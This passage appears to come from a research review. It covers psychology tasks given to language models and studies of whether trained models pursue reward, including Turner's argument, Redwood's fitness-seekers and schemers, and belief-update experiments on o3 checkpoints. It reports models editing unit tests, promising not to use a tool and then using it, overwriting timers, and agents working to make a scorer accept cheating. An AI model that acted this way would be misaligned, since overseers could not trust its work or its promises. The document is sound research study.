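Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested the effect of this knowledge with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In Asch's version, a participant says which of three lines matches a reference line after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the actors. Bose wrote the task out as text, with scripted answers from five other agents. When the prompt presented it as an ordinary group task, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never gave the majority's wrong answer. When the prompt described it as a replication of Asch's experiment, the model gave the wrong answer in 83.3% of trials, and its explanations included the right answer. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed under either description.

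The experiment's name may have indicated which result to produce, or the model may have treated the word "conformity" as an instruction. Either way, a researcher who saw only the 83.3% figure could easily mistake it for a response to social pressure. Memory of the textbook version probably doesn't fully explain the result, because conformity was still 39.2% in the named experiment when Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols.

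Familiarity may matter less in other tasks. *CogGym* (2026) reports that proprietary models could name the paper behind an experiment only 3.26% of the time, and that recognising the paper did not seem to affect how well a model's answers fitted human data. This is fairly weak evidence, since a model can know a task's usual result without knowing which paper used the task. Familiarity also doesn't rule out a real ability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that even human creativity relies heavily on reworking earlier inputs.

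A model can also show the same effect as people while making different errors. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models a memory task in which the player says whether the current letter matches the one two places back. Both people and models wrongly reported a match more often for letters designed to mislead them than for ordinary letters. But the models reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters that didn't match, compared with 7% for people, even though the earlier letters were visible in the prompt.

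Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), its simulated choices in the two-step task reproduce the human range from purely model-free to purely model-based. Centaur was trained to imitate human choices, so this resemblance is expected and is little evidence of how it chooses. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes one possible shortcut, which is to predict a person's next choice from their past choices alone. Someone who has picked A eight times in a row will probably pick A again, and a model could predict this without using the instructions or the rewards.

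### Reversal learning

A task in which the better option changes shows more directly how a model responds to outcomes. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave such a task to DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2. Each model chose between two planets, E and V, 250 times, winning or losing 100 gold coins each time. At first E won 80% of the time and V won 20%, but these chances later became equal or swapped, and kept changing. Each prompt included a warning that the better planet could change and a list of every earlier choice and its result. The model answered with a single letter.

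The chances changed once the player had picked the target planet, normally the better one, in at least seven of the last ten trials. If that hadn't happened after 16 trials, they changed anyway. The chances followed a fixed cycle in one version and a random order in the other, and each model played each version 200 times. The researchers compared the models with human data from an earlier study but didn't say how many people it included.

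All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time. After losses, they switched much less often than people:

| Player | Switched after a loss (fixed / random order) | Trials spent on the old planet after a reversal (fixed / random order) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% / 3.8% | 19.6 / 27.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 23.5% / 21.0% | 7.2 / 10.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% / 20.9% | 7.3 / 10.9 |
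| People | 49.5% | 2.9 |

Staying after a loss is often sensible, so the human rate of 49.5% is not a standard of good play. Suppose a player is 90% sure that E is the planet that wins 80% of the time, and E then loses. If we ignore the possibility that the planets have equal chances, the player should now be about 69% sure, because 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69, and E is still the better bet. After a second loss the figure falls to 36%, and the player should switch.

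The models' totals show that they often stayed with one planet too long. The chances of winning on the two planets always averaged 50%, so a player who chose at random would win about 125 times. In the fixed cycle, DeepSeek averaged only 84 wins, GPT-5.2 averaged 120 and Gemini 126. Persistence reduces wins in this game because the chances change soon after a player settles on the better planet. All three models won more often in the random version, where DeepSeek averaged 118 wins, GPT-5.2 131 and Gemini 136.

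To explain the weak switching, Wang and colleagues fitted reinforcement learning models with separate learning rates for wins and losses. In the fixed cycle, DeepSeek's rates were 0.42 for wins and 0.03 for losses, so a loss hardly changed its value estimates. Gemini's rates were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26, but its choices depended much more strongly on small differences in value. If one planet's value were 0.2 higher, the model fitted to Gemini would choose it about 82% of the time, and the model fitted to humans about 57%.

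The researchers also fitted a slightly different version of the model, in which each outcome also moves the value of the other planet in the opposite direction. Gemini's learning rates then became 0.37 for wins and 0.14 for losses, so it too seemed to learn less from losses. Because the two versions explain the same choices differently, it is risky to treat either set of learning rates as a description of what happens inside Gemini.

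People sometimes neglect bad outcomes too, as Collins found when participants had too many pictures to keep in mind. On present evidence, the similarity to the language models is superficial, because the models had every result in the prompt, and in the planet game people responded to losses far more than any of the models did.

There could still be a deeper similarity if the language models tend to repeat a choice simply because they have made it before, as Collins's habit process does. A long run of E choices in the prompt may make E the most likely next letter, whatever the results of those choices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fitted models omit this bias. Researchers could test for it by keeping the choices in the prompt and swapping the wins and losses. If the language model's next choice stayed the same, it would be following its past choices more than their outcomes.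 Researchers could also use a game with three or more options to test whether the model returns to its most frequent mistakes, as people did in some of Collins's datasets.

### Choosing a goal

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which players choose their own goals, unlike the planet game, where the goal was to collect coins. On each of 144 trials, a player chooses one of six potions to brew, picks two or four ingredients in order, and finds out whether the recipe worked. After these trials, players take a surprise test on all six potions. Human players received no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes, so any effort to learn them was largely their own choice.

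The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur. People spread their choices almost evenly across the six potions. They correctly brewed their chosen potion on 40% of trials, and in the test they got 64% of the same potions right. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse in the test, because they tended to reuse a recipe they had already found. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most similar to people in how often it chose easy potions and repeated a choice, but its test scores were nearly perfect.

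Molinaro and colleagues measured the overall difference between models and people by comparing each run with the person it most resembled. For every model, runs tended to be further from their nearest person than people were from theirs. For the model with the smallest difference, the reported statistic implies that a randomly chosen run was further away than a randomly chosen person about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Telling models to act like the student participants did little to reduce the difference.

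Some results depended on the experimental setup. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in the main experiment, and when the researchers had it reason step by step, its scores fell less between the game and the test. Claude learned much better when the game used acrobatic moves instead of potions. A single version of the game is therefore a poor guide to a model's general tendencies.

Molinaro and colleagues describe models repeatedly brewing a known potion as a sign of "reward hacking", meaning that the model exploits a known solution to get positive feedback. But nobody was training the models during the game, so a successful potion earned no training reward. A model could also repeat a recipe because it interprets the goal of the game as brewing potions successfully.

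### Using ability towards a given goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use "goal-directedness" for how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve the goal in its prompt:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

In one of their tasks, a model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Each measurement of a block is typically off by about 10%, but the model can measure as often as it likes. The researchers separately test how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block. They use the errors from that test to simulate the towers the model would build if it measured every block as carefully.

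If the simulated towers average 17 cm, towers from randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm, the model's goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly even at full effort can still score 1, because the formula compares its performance with its own ability.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and all of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but measured each block only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1, and the ranking of the models was roughly the same across four tasks. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its towers still fell well short of what its measuring ability allowed. Much stronger models have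 since replaced all eight, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

This measure has little to do with the psychologist's two criteria, knowing what an action leads to and currently wanting that outcome. A rat that habitually presses a lever as fast as it can for pellets it no longer wants could score 1 if the researcher counts pellets. Someone who makes tea carelessly, but wouldn't make it if they weren't thirsty, would score low even though the action is goal-directed in the psychologist's sense. The formula takes the goal as given and doesn't measure whether behaviour changes when the outcome loses its appeal. Everitt and colleagues point out that it also ignores any other goals a model may have. For example, a model that has learned to finish tasks quickly might stop measuring for that reason.

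A devaluation test for a language model would be easy to write. A researcher could state in the prompt that going left earns apples and going right earns oranges, then add that apples are now worthless, and have the model choose without seeing any further results. A model that went right would have combined two facts, as a goal-directed rat does. Whether the model wanted oranges would be less clear, because the prompt supplied both the goal and its value.

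### Comparing actions with internal representations

A model may pursue a goal and still fail because its representation of the situation is wrong. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate goal pursuit from such errors by examining activations as well as behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids written as text, and trained a probe to reconstruct each grid from the model's activations.

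The researchers then worked out the best move on the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. Garrett and colleagues' theory similarly attributes the persistence of overtrained rats to a mistaken belief.

The evidence that the model acts on this internal map is incomplete. Overall, about 87% of its moves were correct on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the reconstructed one. The reconstruction is also imprecise, and a move can be correct on it by luck, because there are only four directions and often more than one is correct. In preliminary experiments, changing the activations affected the model's moves only when the researchers changed all the layers together.

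Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This is a little like a habit, in that the model moves towards a familiar object even when it serves no purpose. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

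### Preferences and effort

When researchers repeatedly ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers, the answers often form a consistent ranking. Some rankings include preferences developers probably did not intend, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for the outcomes they rank highly, as one would expect if the rankings reflected desires.

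They first ranked outcomes for each of seven models. The rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts, in a supposed competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people from a terminal illness. Other language models, which didn't see the promised outcome, judged pairs of entries:

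| First prompt | Second prompt | How often judges preferred the entry from the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The result for high-ranked outcomes was indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The models could have done better, since a simple plea improved their work. Letting them reason first made no difference on the essay task, and larger gaps between the two outcomes didn't produce larger gaps in quality.

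The models may not have believed the sponsor was real. Zhou and Ackerman can reply that harmful outcomes, presented in much the same way, did make the work worse, but training to avoid harmful requests could have this effect whether or not a model believes that anything will happen. The experiment also had no human comparison, so it is unclear how much a person's writing would improve in the same imaginary competition. The results are good evidence against inferring a desire from a ranking, but weaker evidence that the models have no desires.

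Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, seem to find the opposite. They had five older models rate how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models tended to do better work on tasks they rated higher (correlations of 0.33 to 0.41), and tended to choose those tasks. But the study compared ratings across different tasks, and a model may give a low rating to a task such as counting to a billion because it would do it badly. The rating would then partly be a forecast of performance. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the stakes.

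Nahum and colleagues also promised models $1,000 for one of two tasks, which made the models more likely to choose it. Encouragement and incentives did not consistently improve the models' work, but telling them that a task was meaningless made it worse. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, because in both, an attractive outcome did not reliably improve the work.

Stated preferences do predict some other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences inferred from models' answers to questions poorly predicted their choices in the last round of economic games, most consistently for the money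 they earned themselves. A ranking may hold for one kind of question but not another, so researchers have to test each kind of behaviour separately.

### Which of the four claims these tasks can test

Decision tasks can show whether consequences shape a model's behaviour within a prompt, but they reveal little about how reward training shaped that behaviour, because the model's weights stay fixed during the task. To study the effects of reward training, researchers would have to give the same task to copies of a model trained with different rewards.

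The tasks can also test for goal-directed action in the psychologist's sense, but only if they guard against relearning in the same way as the devaluation experiments. The planet game did not, because its prompt kept showing the results. Zhou and Ackerman varied the value of the outcome but measured the quality of the model's work rather than which action it chose.

As with the human data, fitting a learning model to a language model's choices gives weak evidence of a shared learning signal. These tasks also can't show that a language model pursues reward itself. Coins, potions and lives saved are outcomes described in a prompt, and the model can aim for them without regard to how a grader would score its answer. A test of reward-seeking has to change what the model believes its grader rewards.

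## Tests of whether trained language models pursue reward

A language model can earn high reward without aiming for it, because reward only weights the updates to the network, but a model could still learn to aim for reward. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who proposed calling reward a "cognition-updater", made the best-known argument against expecting models to learn this aim.

### Turner's argument

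Turner starts from the idea that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, but doesn't by itself create thoughts about reward. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends was probably thinking beforehand that they wanted to see their friends and that the pizza shop was nearby, so these thoughts become more likely to guide them in future. If they had been thinking about setting off their brain's reward circuits, learning would have strengthened that motive instead.

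Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot may work out that the button triggers its learning. This knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, because training has strengthened its tendency to tidy. A robot that wants a tidy room has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

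Training a system to get high reward may not make it pursue reward. Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as running to the right did in the video game CoinRun. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main goal.

Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume it keeps trying every action in every situation. Learning need not lead someone who has never taken cocaine to seek it out, however rewarding the drug would be.

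Turner argued that reward will not become the main goal of systems trained with policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. He accepted that some people care about reward for its own sake, and that AI systems might care about it to a lesser degree.

The writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. This is clearly true of a planner that predicts the reward from each option and picks the option with the highest prediction. PPO and GRPO don't build this step into a language model, but the model could learn something like it.

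Part of the dispute is about the word "goal". The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which a system acts to bring about, from a success metric, which determines what it learns. A piano student may be trying to play a piece well while the teacher's praise determines which habits stick. Reward is a success metric by definition, and Turner claims that it need not also become a target state.

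### Reward hacking and Turner's revision

Language models have since become known for cheating on their tasks. For example, a model may hard-code the answers that the unit tests expect instead of solving the problem. People call this *reward hacking*, a name that suggests the model was pursuing the reward.

In December 2025, Turner argued that the term covers two behaviours. In *specification gaming*, a system finds an unintended way to score well on a flawed task. In *reward optimisation*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by rewriting the program that calculates it. Turner counts nearly all the cheating seen so far as specification gaming. A model that copies the expected answers may simply have learned that copying works.

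Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials, but a model could pursue its grader's approval without ever tampering with the grader. The line between tampering with the reward and exploiting a flaw in the task isn't sharp either. A model that is told to make a program run faster and overwrites the timer to read zero has exploited a flaw in the task by altering the instrument that measures success.

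Turner also withdrew one of the 2022 arguments. Children come to value friends and games long before they learn that brains have reward systems, so early rewards can't strengthen thoughts about those systems. Turner had expected AI systems to start without such knowledge too, but language models are trained on text about graders and reward models before reinforcement learning begins. If a few of a model's answers include reasoning about what the grader will reward, and these answers score better than the others, training will reinforce that reasoning.

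Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, partly because models may imitate the reward-seeking AIs described in their training data. But Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. To disprove this, a system would have to prefer getting more reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself.

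### Fitness-seekers

A model that cares about its grader does not necessarily want reward in particular. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that several related motives are about as plausible. Redwood calls a motive "fit" if it leads to behaviour that helps the motive survive training and influence the model that the developer finally uses. Wanting reward and wanting something that reward leads to are both fit in this sense.

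| Motive | What the model tries to get | Likely response to an offer of maximum reward for open misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | A high score for the whole attempt | Accepts |
| Return on the action | High reward after the current action | Accepts, if the reward follows that action |
| Influence in deployment | To be the version that the developer keeps and uses | Refuses, because the developer would notice |

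When a whole attempt receives a single score at the end, a model that pursues reward on the episode behaves just like one that pursues return on the action, so such training favours neither motive.

Redwood Research considers all three plausible because each is a simple goal that works in every task. A *schemer*, by contrast, performs well in training only to further a long-term plan of its own. Training might gradually remove such a plan, because the model doesn't need it to score well. This argument about which motives would survive training has no experiments to support it, and Redwood expects real models' motives to be blurred and mixed.

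Redwood also describes "honest tests" that could reveal a desire for reward. Developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training in an isolated environment, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants only its current reward should do this even though the developers will find out. But the model may not believe the offer. If developers then train it to pass the test, the training may only teach it to distrust such offers, or may favour a motive that is harder to detect, such as a desire for influence.

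### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of reward-seeking so far. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, changed what models believed about their grader and checked whether their behaviour changed accordingly. Their definition of a grader includes evaluation scorers and monitors used outside training. They count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining.

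The researchers used *synthetic document fine-tuning* to change a model's beliefs. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated an invented claim as fact. They then fine-tuned the model under study to predict the text of these documents. One claim was that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python code that uses list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in one line. The documents described what the grader rewarded but did not show AI models acting on it, so the model had no examples of the behaviour to imitate.

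In early attempts, documents about one party also changed what a model believed about another. After reading that EU law required list comprehensions, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership reasoned that the leadership would want to comply. Similarly, a model that learns that its grader likes comprehensions might assume that users do too, and use them to please users.

The researchers therefore set the grader against a second party. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while another copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. The measure is

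grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points. A negative gap would mean that the users' preference had more influence. A gap of zero could mean that neither party's preference had any influence or that both had equal influence.

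The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, against an invented EU law. Besides comprehensions, they tested preferences about quotation marks and error handling. All were matters of style, chosen so that a model would have little other reason to prefer one option. They averaged across these preferences in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), because a rate already near 0% or 100% can get only slightly closer to that limit. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about as much as a rise from 95% to 98%.

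To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, though less than the original model did. The method therefore detected the right direction of change even where it failed to identify the intended target, so it is more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for judging a single one.

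### Results from the training of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

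The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over all the tasks, grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 when the grader was compared with users, with the leadership and with EU law. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, although the gap between users and EU law also had an estimated 0.98 probability of having grown.

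The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In one task, a model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but a supervisor grants the necessary rights only if the model promises never to use the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that the leadership demands honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse. The researchers ran about 300 attempts for each condition and counted how often the model made the promise and then broke it:

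| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any deception as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would fail unfinished work, made the promise and used the tool anyway. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model suffers negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The difference was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

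Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at a rate close to 87%. Documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore had little effect on its honesty, but those saying that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest. Both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its original level.

Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. This could lower both rates, but it doesn't readily explain why the rates differed so much more in the late checkpoint, since both checkpoints learned from the same two sets of documents.

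The late copy that broke its promise only 9% of the time had read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. It was honest despite its developer's supposed wishes, apparently because it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This copy would have done well on an ordinary honesty test, but the test would not have shown that its honesty depended on this belief.

### Models trained to cheat

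The o3 checkpoints show a trend during one training run, but many things change as a model trains. A more direct test compares a model before and after training that rewards cheating. Redwood trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests. Both models learned to edit the test files.

Højmark and colleagues gave the original and cheating versions of each model the same documents about coding style. For comprehensions on short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before the cheating training to 86 points after it in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The averages are over the grader's three opponents.

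The documents did not mention editing test files. A model that had only learned to edit test files would not change how it builds lists when it learns what a grader prefers, so the training seems to have taught something broader. The increase is also better evidence than the 33 points in the original model, because if the documents about the grader were simply more convincing than the others, that would have affected both versions.

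The smaller change in Kimi is harder to interpret. Redwood had already noticed that Kimi seemed to learn less from the cheating training, which fits the result. But the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, so they may have had less effect on another company's model. In the promise task, Kimi's cheating version did not consistently lean further towards the grader in its coding style, and the estimates were very uncertain.

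### Problems with the measurements

The trend in o3 varied by task. In short Python tasks and in the code written for the promise task, the grader's influence on style clearly grew relative to every opponent's. In tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability that it had grown relative to the users' influence was 0.17, so it more likely shrank. In longer programming exercises, the probability of growth ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the three opponents. Højmark and colleagues do not know why the increase was weaker in the last two sets of tasks.

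Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often in their written reasoning, so they may only have remembered the documents better. To test this, the researchers kept only the answers in which a model correctly recalled at least one party's preference and got none wrong. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each opponent. But the filter kept very few of the early checkpoint's answers, at most 1.1% on each of ten tasks.

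The filter also passes answers in which the model recalls only the grader's preference. Such a model may not notice that this preference conflicts with what users or the leadership want. It may even assume that users want the same thing, which is the confusion the researchers designed the contrast to prevent. In the four sets of tasks where the researchers examined whose preferences the models' reasoning mentioned, the grader's came up far more than anyone else's. The transcript about the broken promise shows that the late checkpoint can recall both sides and follow the grader, but not how often it does so.

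Each reported rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method, the rates differed by at most 6 points. Chance differences between copies are therefore unlikely to explain gaps of 78 points in one checkpoint and 16 in another. But the results may not apply to other models, because the evidence of a trend comes from one training run and mostly short tasks.

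### Stating the belief in the prompt

Telling a model in the prompt what its grader rewards would take much less work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the Apollo and OpenAI researchers, gives an example. A late o3 checkpoint had to give a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

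The forum post *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tracks similar behaviour through training. Later checkpoints were more likely to follow a hint about reward instead of the direct instruction. They also increasingly followed hints about a "score" or "grade", but not hints about a "cost" or "loss", so they weren't just obeying whatever stood out in the prompt. The latest checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt described this as misaligned, or warned that a person would review its reasoning. The released version of o3, which had received safety training, followed the hint less often.

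A more careful version of the test did not confirm the increase in reward-seeking that these results suggest. Højmark and colleagues stated in the prompt which coding style each party preferred, then swapped the preferences. Both the early and late checkpoints favoured the grader's preferred style. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the grader's lead over users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, but its lead over the leadership fell from 50 to 48. When the preferences appeared in the system or developer instructions, the leads were larger at the early checkpoint. On five further tests, each checkpoint was ahead twice and they tied once.

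The researchers think the late checkpoint more often treats such a prompt as a test and tries to work out what the testers want. Human participants who guess the purpose of an experiment can distort its results in a similar way. In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote that the grader preferred double quotation marks and that the test might be about loyalty to OpenAI, then used single quotation marks. It was also worse at following instructions in general, so any preference stated in a prompt would affect it less.

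This explanation is plausible, and stating preferences in a prompt works when a model has explicit instructions to favour one party. But the researchers discount the prompt-based results partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase and had found an increase with the documents. Someone who doesn't share that expectation is left with conflicting results from the two methods about whether reward-seeking grew.

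Commenters on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* debated whether following the hint so openly shows why a model wants reward. One view was that a model with a long-term plan would hide such behaviour, so the checkpoint probably wanted reward for the current task. The opposing view was that such a model might also follow the hint, because before safety training it had little reason to expect bad consequences from being caught.

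### Observations outside controlled tests

Controlled tests alter a model's beliefs and often use artificial tasks. Observing models in ordinary training avoids both problems. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

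In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR concluded that AI agents involved in a security incident at OpenAI had mainly been trying to understand how their evaluation was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents spent days working on ways to make the scorer accept cheating.

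Such incidents show that agents may put a great deal of effort into studying their grader unprompted. Their motive is less certain. An agent might study the grader because it wants a high score, because it thinks the task is to pass the grader, or because other agents have already begun that work. Investigators can't rerun the incident with agents that believe the grader rewards something else, as they could in a controlled test.

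Anthropic used both approaches on Claude Fable 5. It found, using probes, that the model distinguished between training environments that were easier and harder to exploit. Steering the model's activations against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is evidence that the representation affected behaviour during training, but not that the model valued the reward.

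### Comparison with contingency and devaluation tests

The coding experiment by Højmark and colleagues is similar in logic to the tests of goal-directed action in animals, though they don't make the comparison themselves. The action is a style of code, and the outcome is the grader's approval. The documents change the information the model has about which style earns approval.

This experiment comes closest to testing the first criterion for goal-directed action, knowing what the action leads to. Contingency degradation removes the connection between action and outcome, whereas the documents reverse it, as if a rat discovered that pellets now came from the other lever. The copies receive no reward for their code after reading the documents, which prevents relearning, just as withholding the pellets does in a devaluation test. They therefore have to combine the new information with tendencies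 they already have.

The documents don't make approval any less attractive, so the experiment doesn't test the second criterion, currently wanting the outcome. A driver who keeps to whatever speed limit is on the signs will slow down when the number changes, but this doesn't tell us whether the driver fears a fine, cares about safety or slows down without thinking. A model could likewise follow its grader for several reasons, and separating them would take two further changes:

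| Reason for following the grader | If scores no longer have consequences | If high scores lose their appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wants high scores for themselves | Continues | Stops |
| Wants high scores to avoid retraining | Stops | Stops |
| Takes the grader's preference as part of the task | Continues | Continues |
| Follows the grader out of habit | Continues | Continues |

The first change might need only more documents saying that the developer still calculates scores but deletes them unread and no longer uses them in training. A model that followed the grader to avoid retraining would then have no reason to keep following it.

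Making the scores themselves less attractive is harder. Researchers can feed a rat until it is full, but a language model has no known equivalent of being full of reward. They could instead imitate the procedure that makes rats sick. First they would offer a model a high score for doing nothing, as in Turner's choice between reward and the task. If it accepted, they would train it on tasks unrelated to coding until it refused such offers. Then they would give it coding tasks, without further training, and see whether it still used the grader's preferred style.

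The researchers would also have to check that the model still knew which style the grader preferred, and that it refused the same offer in the coding environment. Otherwise the model might keep using that style because it believed that scores were undesirable only in the other tasks, the same kind of mistake that could make an overtrained rat keep pressing. A preference that the model had learned to follow for the users' sake could serve the same purpose as the second food. If the model stopped following the grader's preference but still followed the users', a general loss of ability or obedience would be unlikely to explain the change.

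If a model stopped following the grader under these conditions, that would be good evidence that it had been acting to get the score. If it also kept following the grader when scores had no consequences, that would suggest it pursued the score for its own sake. If a model refused the offers but then kept following the grader, the result would be harder to interpret. The model might be acting from habit, or it might have learned to refuse rewards only when the offer looked like a test.

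## When two systems count as the same kind of learner

A devaluation test measures one property of one system, but people often draw much broader conclusions from the shared name "reinforcement learning". In an online debate on the topic, one commenter argued that reinforcement signals carried by dopamine essentially control human attention and behaviour, and that natural selection built a lot of complex architecture around those signals. The commenter also thought the success of RLHF had made earlier doubts about reinforcement learning look dated.

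*Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, a forum essay older than today's chatbots, accepts that reinforcement learning can handle simple tasks with clear rewards but denies that it could control a whole intelligent system. Its example is a student in a library solving an equation that calls for L'Hôpital's rule, from calculus. If reward alone explained this behaviour, the essay argues, the student must earlier have tried the rule by chance, instead of jumping on the table and singing, and then got a dopamine hit for it. According to the essay, behaviourist psychologists kept adding "extra machinery" to explain such cases, until that machinery, rather than reward, explained nearly all of the behaviour.

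### What the success of RLHF shows about brains

Reward-trained language models are evidence against part of the essay. It estimated that a reinforcement learner as clever as Winnie the Pooh would need a computer made from every molecule in the universe. Reinforcement learning has since made language models more reliable at solving competition mathematics problems, using much smaller computers.

But a method can work in engineering without being the one brains use. A pocket calculator multiplies reliably, for example, but doesn't show how children multiply. An engineering success would be better evidence about brains if engineers had copied a mechanism from the brain and found that the copied part was what made the method work. DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games partly meets this condition, because it drew on ideas about dopamine and how the brain replays memories. But an article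 in the magazine Asterisk points out that the network design behind language models takes little from the brain. RLHF therefore removes one objection to the commenter's view, namely that reinforcement learning could never work for complex behaviour, but gives the view little positive support.

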